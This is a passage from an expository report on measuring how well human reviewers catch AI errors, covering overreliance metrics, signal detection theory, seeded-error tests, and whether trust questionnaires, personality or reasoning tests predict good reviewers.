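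| Underreliance rate | Right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | Wrong outputs accepted |
| Relative AI reliance | Times the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ times they were first wrong and the AI was right | Cases where the two first agreed |
| Relative self-reliance | Times the person kept their right answer ÷ times they were first right and the AI was wrong | Cases where the two first agreed |

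Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced the last two measures in 2023 to distinguish deferring to the AI from independently agreeing with it. Making this distinction requires an answer the reviewer gave without the AI's help.

The distinction can change a result greatly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. When it contradicted a person's first judgement, the person adopted its advice 34 percent of the time when the AI was right and 20 percent when it was wrong.

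Those averages imply that the AI was wrong in 23 of every 100 decisions. In about 10 of the 23, the person had made the same mistake alone. In the other 13, the person had been right alone but switched to the AI's wrong answer in two or three. If people keep an answer that the AI agrees with, as Berger and colleagues assume, they accepted about 55 percent of the AI's errors. They accepted only 20 percent of the errors they had avoided alone. Raees and Papangelis give a third formula, which divides those two or three cases by all initial disagreements and would put overreliance at about 8 percent.

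All three figures describe the same behaviour, so a claim that reviewers "overrely 20 percent of the time" means little without its formula. The 55 percent figure matters most to the people affected by the decisions, since it includes every error that gets through. But reviewers would have made about four-fifths of those errors without the AI, and telling them to distrust it would not have given them the right answer. For example, a benefits officer who accepts an error because they don't know how the rules treat overtime needs to learn those rules.

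### Discernment and suspicion

Signal detection theory uses a reviewer's overreliance and underreliance rates to calculate two measures: how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, and how readily they suspect an output is wrong. Psychologists developed the theory for tasks such as spotting a faint signal among noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

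The theory assumes that each output looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong outputs look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap, since some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. The reviewer rejects any output that looks more suspicious than a certain level, called the rejection threshold. Discernment is how far apart the two groups are in how suspicious they look.

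To calculate both, let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects and F the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. H is therefore 1 minus the overreliance rate, and F is the underreliance rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

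c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d-prime of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell right outputs from wrong ones at all. The criterion, c, is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the two groups. It is higher for a reviewer who is reluctant to reject and lower for one who rejects readily. (Some researchers, including Berger and colleagues, count acceptance as the positive response, which reverses the sign of c.)

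Suppose three reviewers each check the same 200 outputs, of which 20 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected | Overall accuracy | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 20 (40%) | 9 of 180 (5%) | 89.5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| B | 17 of 20 (85%) | 18 of 180 (10%) | 89.5% | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| C | 14 of 20 (70%) | 36 of 180 (20%) | 79% | 1.37 | 0.16 |

For A, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d-prime is −0.25 + 1.64 = 1.39.

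Reviewers A and B are equally accurate, but A lets through 12 errors and B only three, while B rejects nine more correct outputs. If letting an error through is worse than rejecting a correct output, B is the better reviewer, but their accuracy scores don't show this. Someone who accepted all 200 outputs without reading them would score 90 percent, higher than either A or B.

Accuracy is misleading here because right outputs are much more common than wrong ones. A reviewer with A's discernment would catch only about four of the 20 errors at the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. A manager who rewards accuracy alone therefore encourages reviewers to let most errors through.

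A and C have almost the same discernment. C catches six more errors, and so looks much more careful, only because C rejects more outputs, correct and incorrect alike. If A's manager told A to be more suspicious and A obeyed, A's results would be roughly the same as C's.

C catches six more errors than A but wrongly rejects 27 more outputs, or 4.5 for each extra error caught. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much harm missed errors and wrong rejections do. It could be worthwhile when a missed error means a missed cancer and a wrong rejection means a second look at a scan. It would not be worthwhile if each wrong rejection delayed someone's benefits by a month and the typical error were a misspelt street name.

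If A became suspicious enough to catch 17 errors without becoming more discerning, A would also reject about 65 correct outputs, while B rejects 18. A programme that only makes reviewers more distrustful can therefore still report that they catch more errors, even though they are no better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Berger and colleagues used this approach to explain why people gained less from AI advice than they could have. People adopted 34 percent of right advice and 20 percent of wrong advice, which corresponds to a d-prime of only about 0.4. They distinguished poorly between good and bad advice, and they also took too little of it. This d-prime covers only cases where the person and the AI disagreed, so it isn't comparable with the three reviewers' scores.

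A reviewer's d-prime also depends on which errors are tested and how they are presented. Someone may be good at finding arithmetic mistakes but very poor at finding invented legal citations, and a single score averages the two. In *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, changing the information people saw before or during a checking task significantly changed how well they detected errors. The standard formulas also assume that a reviewer's suspicion varies as much across correct outputs as across wrong ones, which may not be true.

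These measures also require each output to be clearly right or wrong. That is easier to establish for a diagnosis or a yes-or-no recommendation than for a chatbot's report, which may contain nine sound paragraphs and a false one. Researchers can score each factual claim separately, or decide beforehand which faults are serious enough that a reviewer should not accept the whole report.

### Running a seeded-error test

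In a seeded-error test, an organisation places known mistakes among the AI outputs and records whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic ran such a test with dangerous commands, but each tester received only one, so the results were very weak evidence about any individual.

The seeded errors should resemble the system's real ones, and the easiest way to get them is to collect mistakes it has actually made. Invented errors may be too obvious, or wrong in ways that the system never is. The organisation also needs to know the right answer for every output in the test, including those it believes are correct. Otherwise, when a reviewer finds an error that nobody planted, the organisation may count this as rejecting a correct output.

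Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show one way to build test tasks. They wrote 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements. Each task had a correct version and a version whose recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the evidence of the fault was always on the screen. Because the versions are paired, a difference in how often reviewers reject them can't come from one set of tasks being harder. If the reviewers are human, each person should see only one version of a task, because seeing both would reveal the answer.

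The reviewers in that experiment were five AI models, not people, but the results show why a test needs correct outputs as well as wrong ones. The models caught over 99 percent of the errors. But one model also rejected 58 percent of correct recommendations, and this rose to 96 percent when the assistant gave a more detailed account of how it had supposedly checked its work. That model would have scored nearly full marks on a test made up entirely of errors, even though it was rejecting almost everything.

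Chen and colleagues also found that when a model rejected a wrong recommendation, it named the requirement the recommendation broke in 98 percent of cases. Human reviewers should have to name the broken requirement too, because someone who rejects an output for the wrong reason has caught the error by luck. Where reviewers can edit outputs, the organisation should count an error as caught only if the edit removes it.

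Testers should mix the seeded errors into ordinary work without warning, and about as often as errors occur in real use, because people search differently when errors are rare. Somebody must also remove every seeded error that reviewers miss before anyone acts on it, so that, for example, a fake refusal of benefits doesn't reach a real claimant.

If a reviewer catches all 20 errors or rejects no correct outputs, the rate is 1 or 0, and z is infinite. The usual solution is to add half a case to the count and one to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 ÷ 21, or about 98 percent. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction when measuring whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones.

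A larger problem is that a reviewer's score depends partly on chance. Reviewer C caught 14 of 20 errors, or 70 percent. By Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 percent, so C may miss as many as half of all errors or as few as one in seven. Reviewer A's interval runs from 22 to 61 percent, which overlaps with C's even though C caught nearly twice as many errors.

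The d-prime scores are uncertain too. The usual approximation gives C an interval of roughly 0.75 to 2.0 and B one of 1.6 to 3.0. These intervals also overlap, even though B caught more errors and wrongly rejected half as many outputs. An organisation that ranked its reviewers on such a test, or dismissed the lowest scorer, would be acting partly on chance. The student in Skitka's simulator who followed none of the six false instructions could also, by Wilson's method, have a long-run rate of following them as high as 39 percent.

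With 100 seeded errors and the same 70 percent catch rate, the interval narrows to between 60 and 78 percent. If one output in ten is wrong, the reviewer has to check 1,000 outputs to encounter that many errors. This may be feasible for someone who handles hundreds of short items a day, but not for someone who reads long reports. An organisation can shorten the test by raising the share of errors, but the result is then a weaker guide to how the reviewer will perform when errors are rare. It can also combine the results of many reviewers, which gives a more precise figure for the group but doesn't identify the weakest reviewers.

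The test also needs the reviewers' unaided answers. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. This order shows exactly when the advice changed someone's mind, but most review doesn't work this way. A benefits officer, for example, normally sees the recommendation before forming a view of the claim. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, and *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* suggests that answering first may also change how people perceive the advice.

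A safer method is to randomly assign equally difficult cases so that reviewers decide some without the AI and check the AI's outputs on others. This can't show what a reviewer would have thought about a particular output, but it shows how often reviewers make the same kinds of mistake alone, without changing the review being measured.

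## Selecting reviewers by attitude and personality

An organisation learns little about one person from a seeded-error test unless that person checks hundreds of outputs. A questionnaire takes ten minutes, so an employer might prefer to ask applicants how they feel about machines and hire based on their answers.

Psychologists have written questionnaires measuring trust in machines since the early 1990s, partly to identify people who will fail to notice a machine's mistakes. Most of the evidence for these questionnaires concerns stated attitudes. People who report trusting machines in general also tend to report trusting the particular machine they are using. Far fewer studies have checked whether these people miss more errors.

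### Questionnaires about trust and complacency

Propensity to trust machines is a person's stable tendency to trust a machine before knowing anything about it. In the usual questionnaire, people rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This tendency is only partly related to trust in other people. Everett and colleagues report that trust in automation and trust in other people correlate at about 0.45 in England, and less in Germany and Singapore. An applicant who readily trusts colleagues may therefore be wary of software.

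The perfect automation schema is the belief that machines perform flawlessly. Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, divided it into high expectations of machines' performance and all-or-none beliefs, the view that a machine either works perfectly or is useless. In two studies, people filled in a questionnaire on these beliefs and then worked with imperfect automated aids. Those with stronger all-or-none beliefs lost more trust after the aid made errors, but high expectations did not predict the loss. Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, cite three later studies in which people with higher expectations had more trust.

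In principle, an employer could use high expectations to predict overreliance, and all-or-none beliefs to predict who might start rejecting good outputs after one large error, as many of Dietvorst's forecasters did. But these studies measured trust, so they don't show that people with either trait accept or reject more outputs.

The third questionnaire measures complacency potential, a person's tendency to check machines less than they should. The original scale dates from 1993, and some of its items concern video recorders and library card catalogues. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) introduced ten new statements that don't mention particular devices. These turned out to form two scales, one about using automation to relieve a heavy workload and the other about whether automation is worth monitoring once it is running.

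Merritt and colleagues gave all these questionnaires to 475 online workers. They also asked the workers how often they would monitor a machine if they were very busy, in five imagined situations such as riding in a self-driving car. A negative correlation in the table means people with higher scores said they would monitor less.

| Scale | Sample item | Correlation with intended monitoring |
|---|---|---|
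| Propensity to trust machines | "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" | −0.15 |
| High expectations | "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions" | −0.25 |
| All-or-none beliefs | "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken" | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Complacency potential, 1993 | "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller" | −0.08 (not significant) |
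| Complacency potential, 2019: workload | "Automation should be used to ease people's workload" | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Complacency potential, 2019: monitoring | "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" | −0.38 |

The 1993 scale did badly, perhaps because it mostly measures how much people trust machines, and people who trust a machine can still monitor it. The scale correlated at 0.54 with propensity to trust machines but only at 0.05 with the new monitoring scale.

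The perfect automation schema scale also had problems. Its two halves had been only weakly related in 2015, but here they correlated at 0.60 after correction for measurement error, and people's answers within each half were not very consistent. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023) have since revised the scale in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*. The second half of their version measures how unforgiving people are when a machine fails.

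The monitoring scale seems to be the best candidate, but its correlation of −0.38 accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in people's answers about the imagined situations. The scale and those answers also measure nearly the same thing, since someone who calls monitoring a waste of time will naturally say they wouldn't do much of it.

People also support checking automation more in principle than in practice. On average, the workers agreed that they should pay attention to an automated aid's performance even when it can help them, but they were evenly split on whether it is usually necessary to pay much attention to automation while it is running. An employer who asked only about the principle would learn very little, because almost every applicant would give the same answer.

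### From stated intentions to missed failures

People's stated willingness to use AI can differ greatly from their actual use. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave 498 American adults four short tasks each, such as adding two numbers or writing a thank-you note, with a chatbot available beside the answer box. A separate group only read the tasks and said whether they would rather do them alone or with AI. That group chose AI for 33 percent of the tasks, but the people who did the tasks used it for 47 percent. Almost nobody said they would use AI to work out what day comes two days after Monday, but more than a fifth of the people given that question used it.

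This doesn't rule out using stated intentions to compare applicants. If everyone underestimated their use of AI by the same amount, the ranking would still be right. The experiment can't show whether they did, because one group made the predictions and another did the tasks.

The best-known test of whether a complacency questionnaire predicts missed failures dates from 1993 and had only 24 participants. In *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh and colleagues, 1993), people with no pilot training steered and managed the fuel by hand in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to spot any that it missed. Among people who scored high on the 1993 scale, higher scores correlated with detecting fewer failures (r = −0.42).

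That is a fairly strong link, though Singh and colleagues called it modest, and it held only within the high-scoring group. If that group was half of the participants, or 12 people, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.80 to +0.20, so the true relationship could be anywhere from very strong to slightly reversed.

They also found that people detected significantly fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. In the constant condition, those who felt energetic at the start initially caught more failures. A reviewer's alertness on the day may therefore matter as well as their lasting attitudes, and a hiring questionnaire cannot measure that in advance.

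*An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures* (DeVries, 2001) also examined proneness to boredom and to everyday mental slips, and concluded that such traits influence who becomes complacent. They seem worth testing again with modern systems, since much review work is dull.

### Why general attitudes matter most at the start

A new reviewer can base their trust in a system only on their general view of machines. After a few weeks, their experience with the system should affect their trust more than that general view does. Hoff and Bashir's *Trust in automation* (2015), a review of 127 studies, distinguishes three sources of trust: the person's disposition, the situation, and what the person has learned about the system.

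The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes that general beliefs stand in for information when people know little about a system, and that their influence shrinks as information accumulates. A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose one reviewer expects a system to be right 95 percent of the time and another expects 70 percent. Each holds their expectation as firmly as if they had already seen ten outputs. They then check 90 outputs, of which 72 are right, and learn the correct answer each time:

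first reviewer: (9.5 + 72) ÷ 100 = 81.5 percent

second reviewer: (7 + 72) ÷ 100 = 79 percent

The gap between them has shrunk from 25 points to 2.5, so a questionnaire that told them apart well on their first day would help little by the end of the week.

In 2008, Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen found that people's trust in an automated system was related to extraversion and a trusting disposition. Gallimore and colleagues note that the link was strongest early on, before people had a basis for judging the system.

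Disposition may also affect trust through feelings. In *More Than a Feeling* (2021), Miller, Kraus and colleagues had a humanoid household robot approach people twice. The results suggested that people with a low propensity to trust automation initially trusted the robot less, partly because they felt more anxious about it. A benefits officer reading recommendations on a screen probably feels less of this anxiety, because no robot is approaching them.

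The calculation above assumed that the reviewers always learned the right answer, which they seldom do. If they had noticed only nine of the 18 errors, they would have counted the other nine as correct and concluded that the system was right about 90 percent of the time, when the true figure was 80. Their starting attitudes would have faded just as much, but both reviewers would trust the system too much. Experience can therefore bring reviewers' estimates closer together even when those estimates are wrong.

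A questionnaire about general attitudes is likely to be most informative for short assignments or for reviewers who often move to unfamiliar systems, and least informative for reviewers who will check the same system for years.

### Personality, age and gender

Many employers already use personality tests, most of them based on the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Everett and colleagues conclude that people high in extraversion, openness or agreeableness tend to trust AI systems more readily, but the individual findings are about specific kinds of systems. Extraverts report more trust in AI-enabled user interfaces, people high in openness report more trust in robots and self-driving vehicles, and agreeable people report more trust in conversational AI.

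People high in attachment anxiety, who worry that those close to them will reject or leave them, report less trust in several kinds of AI. An employer would struggle to justify asking applicants about their close relationships, and there is no sign that the answers would show who catches errors.

The personality traits that researchers have tested have predicted little about people's behaviour. Singh and colleagues found that extraversion was unrelated to how well people monitored the automation. In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics*, Drzakowski (2005) had 253 students search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with an automatic screener they could choose to use. The students' trust in that particular screener and their liking for it had a significant effect on whether they used it or how they monitored it, but their extraversion and conscientiousness did not.

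The result for conscientiousness is surprising, because careful and dutiful people seem like the ones an employer would want to check work. Conscientious students may behave much like other students in a one-hour simulation, but Drzakowski's experiment can't rule out that conscientiousness matters more after several months in a repetitive job.

Everett and colleagues report that meta-analyses find inconsistent effects of age and gender on trust, or none. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a meta-analysis of 65 articles, found that characteristics of the person predict trust in AI, as do characteristics of the AI and of the situation. The Air Force paper cites research in which younger people and men were more inclined to use technology, but being inclined to use technology is different from trusting its outputs.

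Some of the inconsistency probably arises because researchers studied different machines. Gallimore and colleagues showed 200 people a two-minute video of a security robot checking badges. It let two men through, then fired a dazzling strobe light at a third, who looked confused and kept trying to scan his badge. The video left unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault. Women reported more trust in the robot than men did. But Everett and colleagues cite a study of older adults and robots designed to assist them in which men were more trusting. Neither result helps much in predicting who will catch a wrong benefits decision. The size of age and gender effects also varies between cultures, as does average trust in AI (see the section on recruiting in different countries).

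*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) studied how 200 people, broadly representative of American adults by age and gender, used a chatbot's advice. Men were slightly less likely than women to ask for advice, but the difference was barely significant and the researchers tested many others. Among people who took the advice, neither age nor gender predicted how closely they followed it, and the correlation with age was 0.00. Employers in many countries are not allowed to select by age or sex, and this evidence suggests that doing so would not help them choose better reviewers.

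### Using AI and accepting its mistakes

Drzakowski pointed out that people working with automation decide whether to use the system and, once they do, whether to monitor it for errors. A reviewer's employer has already made the first decision. An attitude that predicts only who chooses to use AI is therefore much less useful to a manager hiring reviewers than to a company selling AI.

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people with more positive general attitudes toward AI used the chatbot on more tasks (coefficient 0.26, p < 0.001). The experiment measured these attitudes with a four-item scale, with statements such as "I think AI technology is positive for humanity". Need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, did not predict use (−0.07, p = 0.50).

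But the researchers counted someone as using AI if they sent the chatbot even one message. Some participants only wanted to double-check an answer they had already worked out, much as a good reviewer might, and others were curious and ignored the reply. Participants also filled in the attitude scale after the tasks, so using the chatbot may have influenced their attitudes.

People's first tasks also affected how much they used AI later. In another experiment, with 592 people, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned some to complete two tasks with AI and others to complete two alone. When everyone could then choose whether to use AI, the first group used it on 44.5 percent of the easy tasks and the second on 27.7 percent. Because assignment was random, the groups probably didn't differ much in attitude beforehand. A new reviewer's first hour of work may therefore affect their habits, whatever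 attitudes they reported when applying, although the experiment didn't follow anyone beyond the session.

Colombatto and colleagues measured asking for advice separately from following it. Their participants planned four events, such as a staff retreat and a camping trip, and could press a button to see a chatbot's plan. They did so for 81 percent of the events. The researchers measured reliance as the similarity between each person's final plan and the chatbot's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many people barely changed the chatbot's plan, and 53 percent of the plans written with advice scored above 0.8.

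People who thought AI was helpful for the task asked for advice more often, and people who thought they were good at planning events asked less often. None of the general beliefs about AI significantly predicted how closely people followed the advice they received. As in Yu's experiment, participants rated these beliefs at the end, which makes the result harder to interpret. But people who had just copied a plan might be expected to rate the AI more favourably, which would have produced a link, and the researchers found none.

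Confidence about the specific task did predict reliance slightly. Before each event, people rated their confidence in the AI's information and in their own ability to plan the event. Similarity was 0.02 higher for each standard deviation increase in confidence in the AI, and 0.03 lower for each standard deviation increase in self-confidence. People who used AI more often in daily life also followed the advice slightly more closely (r = 0.16).

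The researchers had also secretly deleted an important step from each of the chatbot's plans, much like a seeded error. People who took the advice included the missing step in 15 percent of their plans, compared with 30 percent among those who planned alone. People had chosen whether to ask the chatbot, so the advice may not explain the whole difference. Confidence in the AI did not predict whether they included the step. So few people did that a weak relationship would have been hard to detect, but the result gives employers no reason to think that sceptical applicants will notice a missing step.

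In Shaw and Nave's experiments, however, which the next section describes, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Attitudes may therefore matter more for some tasks than for others. Most review work is also closer to an experiment in which the AI gives definite wrong answers than to one in which it leaves something out of a camping plan.

### How much a questionnaire could improve a team

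Suppose that an employer does find a questionnaire that predicts error-catching, and uses it to choose between applicants. If scores and catch rates both roughly follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is:

gain = r × (average score of those hired, in standard deviations above the mean) × (standard deviation of catch rates)

Suppose the correlation r is 0.3 and applicants catch 60 percent of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. None of these figures comes from a study of real reviewers, and a correlation of 0.3 is optimistic given the evidence above.

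If the employer hires the top half of applicants, those hired score about 0.8 standard deviations above the average applicant. The gain in errors caught is 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.24 standard deviations, which is 3.6 percentage points. The team would catch 63.6 percent of errors, compared with 60 percent for a randomly chosen team.

The questionnaire would also misclassify many people. At a correlation of 0.3, about 40 percent of those hired would be below average at catching errors, and about 40 percent of those turned away would be above average.

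Hiring only the top tenth would raise the catch rate more, by about 8 points, but the employer would need ten applicants for every post. If the correlation were only 0.15, as it was between propensity to trust machines and intended monitoring, hiring the top half would raise the catch rate by just 1.8 points.

Even the 3.6 points might not be a real improvement, because selecting people who distrust machines could simply lower the team's threshold for rejecting outputs. If it did, and the new team had the same discernment as the old one (a d-prime of 1.4), the new team would catch three or four more errors in 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, but would also reject about 19 more correct outputs. None of the studies in this section reports whether these attitudes or traits are related to discernment.

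Applicants also have a reason to give the answers an employer wants, whereas the participants in these studies had nothing to gain by seeming watchful. Applicants can easily guess whether to agree that monitoring is a waste of time, and if most guess right, their scores will hardly differ.

A short test of the work itself would probably do better than the questionnaire, though it can't rank individuals precisely. With 20 planted errors per applicant, chance would typically move a score up or down by about 10 points. If true catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, as assumed above, test scores would still correlate with them at about 0.8. Hiring the top-scoring half would then raise the average catch rate by nearly 10 points, almost three times the gain from the questionnaire. This assumes that the planted errors resemble those in the job, and that applicants check no more carefully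 in the test than they would at work. The test would also need correct outputs, or people who reject everything could get the highest scores.

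## Selecting reviewers by reasoning ability and thinking style

The evidence that short reasoning tests pick out better reviewers of AI outputs is mixed, and much of it comes from tasks in which people could work out the answer for themselves. Many employers already give these tests, and finding a mistake in an AI's output seems to call for the same skill. Applicants also can't fake a right answer on a reasoning test the way they can tell an employer what it wants to hear about monitoring machines.

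### What the tests measure

Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, is a preference rather than a skill, so researchers measure it with a questionnaire. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) includes the statement "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Applicants can fake their answers to this questionnaire as easily as on an attitude scale.

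Cognitive reflection is the tendency to question the first answer that comes to mind. The best-known problem for measuring it comes from a test Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. The ball costs five cents. The sums are easy, so the problem mostly tests whether people check their first thought.

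Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. A typical question asks which number comes next in the series 3, 4, 6, 9, 13. (It is 18, because the gap grows by one each time.)

Working memory is how much information a person can hold in mind and use at once. Repeating a list of digits backwards is a common test.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions to be wrong

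Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) is the most direct test of whether such traits protect people from wrong AI answers. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Each participant was given seven problems of the bat-and-ball kind, along with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

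The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. Those 121 answered 45.8 percent of the problems correctly. People with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 percent when its answer was wrong. Both figures include the nearly half of problems on which people never opened the chat.

When people did consult the chatbot, they followed its correct answers 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time. This corresponds to a d-prime of roughly 0.6, which means they could tell correct answers from wrong ones, but not well.

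The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those without it. Receiving more wrong answers from the chatbot did not significantly lower their confidence.

### Which people followed the wrong answers

After working on the problems, participants completed short scales of trust in AI and need for cognition, and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. The table gives odds ratios from the first experiment for a person one standard deviation above average on each trait. A ratio above 1 means the behaviour is more likely.

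| Trait | Consulting the chatbot | Solving the problem when the chatbot was wrong | Following a wrong answer after consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 0.36 | 3.47 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 1.96 | 0.23 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.74 (not significant) |

Someone who follows wrong answers 80 percent of the time does so at odds of 4 to 1. For a similar person one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence, multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.23 gives odds of 0.92 to 1, or about 48 percent. A similar person one standard deviation higher in trust would follow wrong answers about 93 percent of the time.

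People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, did better when the chatbot was wrong, but they also consulted it less. Once they had consulted it, they weren't reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer, though the estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 1.51) and the study could have missed a real benefit. Much of their advantage may have come from not consulting the chatbot, which isn't an option for reviewers because their job begins with reading the output.

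Trust also strongly predicted following wrong answers, which supports the use of attitude questionnaires more than most of the evidence in the last section does. However, participants rated their trust after the task, so relying on the chatbot may have raised it.

Shaw and Nave also measured need for closure, a preference for a definite answer over continued uncertainty. People who scored higher on it followed the chatbot more often once they had consulted it (odds ratio 2.11). Shaw and Nave measured it only in this experiment and the result was barely significant, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to hire reviewers.

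The table can't include cognitive reflection because the experiments used the cognitive reflection test as the task. They therefore can't show whether people who score high on that test would catch errors in other kinds of work.

### Adding time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, all 485 people had the chatbot for six of the seven problems, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent on the one unaided problem, and from 51.9 to 38.9 percent on the six with the chatbot.

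The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether incentives and feedback would help. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. The other group received neither.

The d-prime values below are calculated from the group averages, for problems on which people consulted the chatbot:

| Group | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d-prime |
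|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.6 |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.2 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.1 |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

People with 30 seconds followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Some who appeared to reject an answer may have run out of time, and the difference between the timed and untimed groups was not significant. Still, there is no sign that the timed group could tell right answers from wrong ones.

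Pay and feedback doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, and people also rejected fewer right ones, so they became more discerning and not just more suspicious. The experimenters assigned people to the groups at random, so the improvement can't come from one group being cleverer. Discernment on such problems evidently depends a good deal on how hard people try and what they know about the chatbot's record, although we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback. Even with pay and feedback, people still followed most of the wrong answers.

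The second experiment also weakens the case for selecting reviewers by ability. Trust in AI again predicted following the chatbot (odds ratio about 2.5), but fluid intelligence (about 1.1) and need for cognition (about 0.8) were not significant predictors. Fluid intelligence had a large effect in the first experiment, and the difference may be partly because most people in the second took part online.

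Shaw and Nave then pooled all the data. When people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2 percent of the time, rejected it and solved the problem 19.7 percent of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7.1 percent of the time. The odds of following the wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the problem again fell with each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence (odds ratio 0.37) and need for cognition (0.46), and rose with trust (4.36).

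That comparison favours people who are good at puzzles, because a rejection counts only if the person also finds the right answer. Some reviewers do have to supply the correct answer, but the pooled ratios may overstate how much ability matters for those who only have to send a doubtful output back.

### Whether following the chatbot was a mistake

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. They concede that surrender isn't inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal.

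The concession deserves more attention than it gets in their argument. The chatbot was wrong half the time only because the experimenters set it up that way. People who had used ordinary chatbots had good reason to expect better, and a current model would rarely get such problems wrong on its own.

Access to this chatbot even helped people on balance. If it is right with probability p, and people behave as they did in the first experiment, then:

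expected accuracy = 0.710 × p + 0.315 × (1 − p)

If the chatbot is right half the time (p = 0.5), the expected accuracy of people using it is 51 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for people working alone. If it is right 95 percent of the time, their expected accuracy would be 69 percent. People would do better without the chatbot only if it were right less than about 36 percent of the time.

The 79.8 percent figure also includes people who would have made the same mistake anyway. The chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. It would be odd to say that someone surrendered to the chatbot when it only confirmed the answer they already had in mind, such as "ten cents".

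But this can't explain all of it. In the second experiment, people without a time limit who used the chatbot at least twice solved only 20.4 percent of the problems it got wrong. The whole untimed group solved 46.9 percent unaided. The frequent users scored no lower in fluid intelligence than people who rarely or never used the chatbot, so they probably weren't just weaker at such problems. Many of them seem to have accepted wrong answers they could have corrected.

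It is harder to tell whether people accepted the chatbot's answers without thinking, because the experiments recorded which answer they gave but not whether they tried to check it. Nobody had asked them to check the chatbot. Reviewers explicitly told to look for errors might do better, but people approved dangerous commands for Anthropic's coding agent, which suggests that the reviewer role alone doesn't guarantee better results.

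### Need for cognition in other tasks

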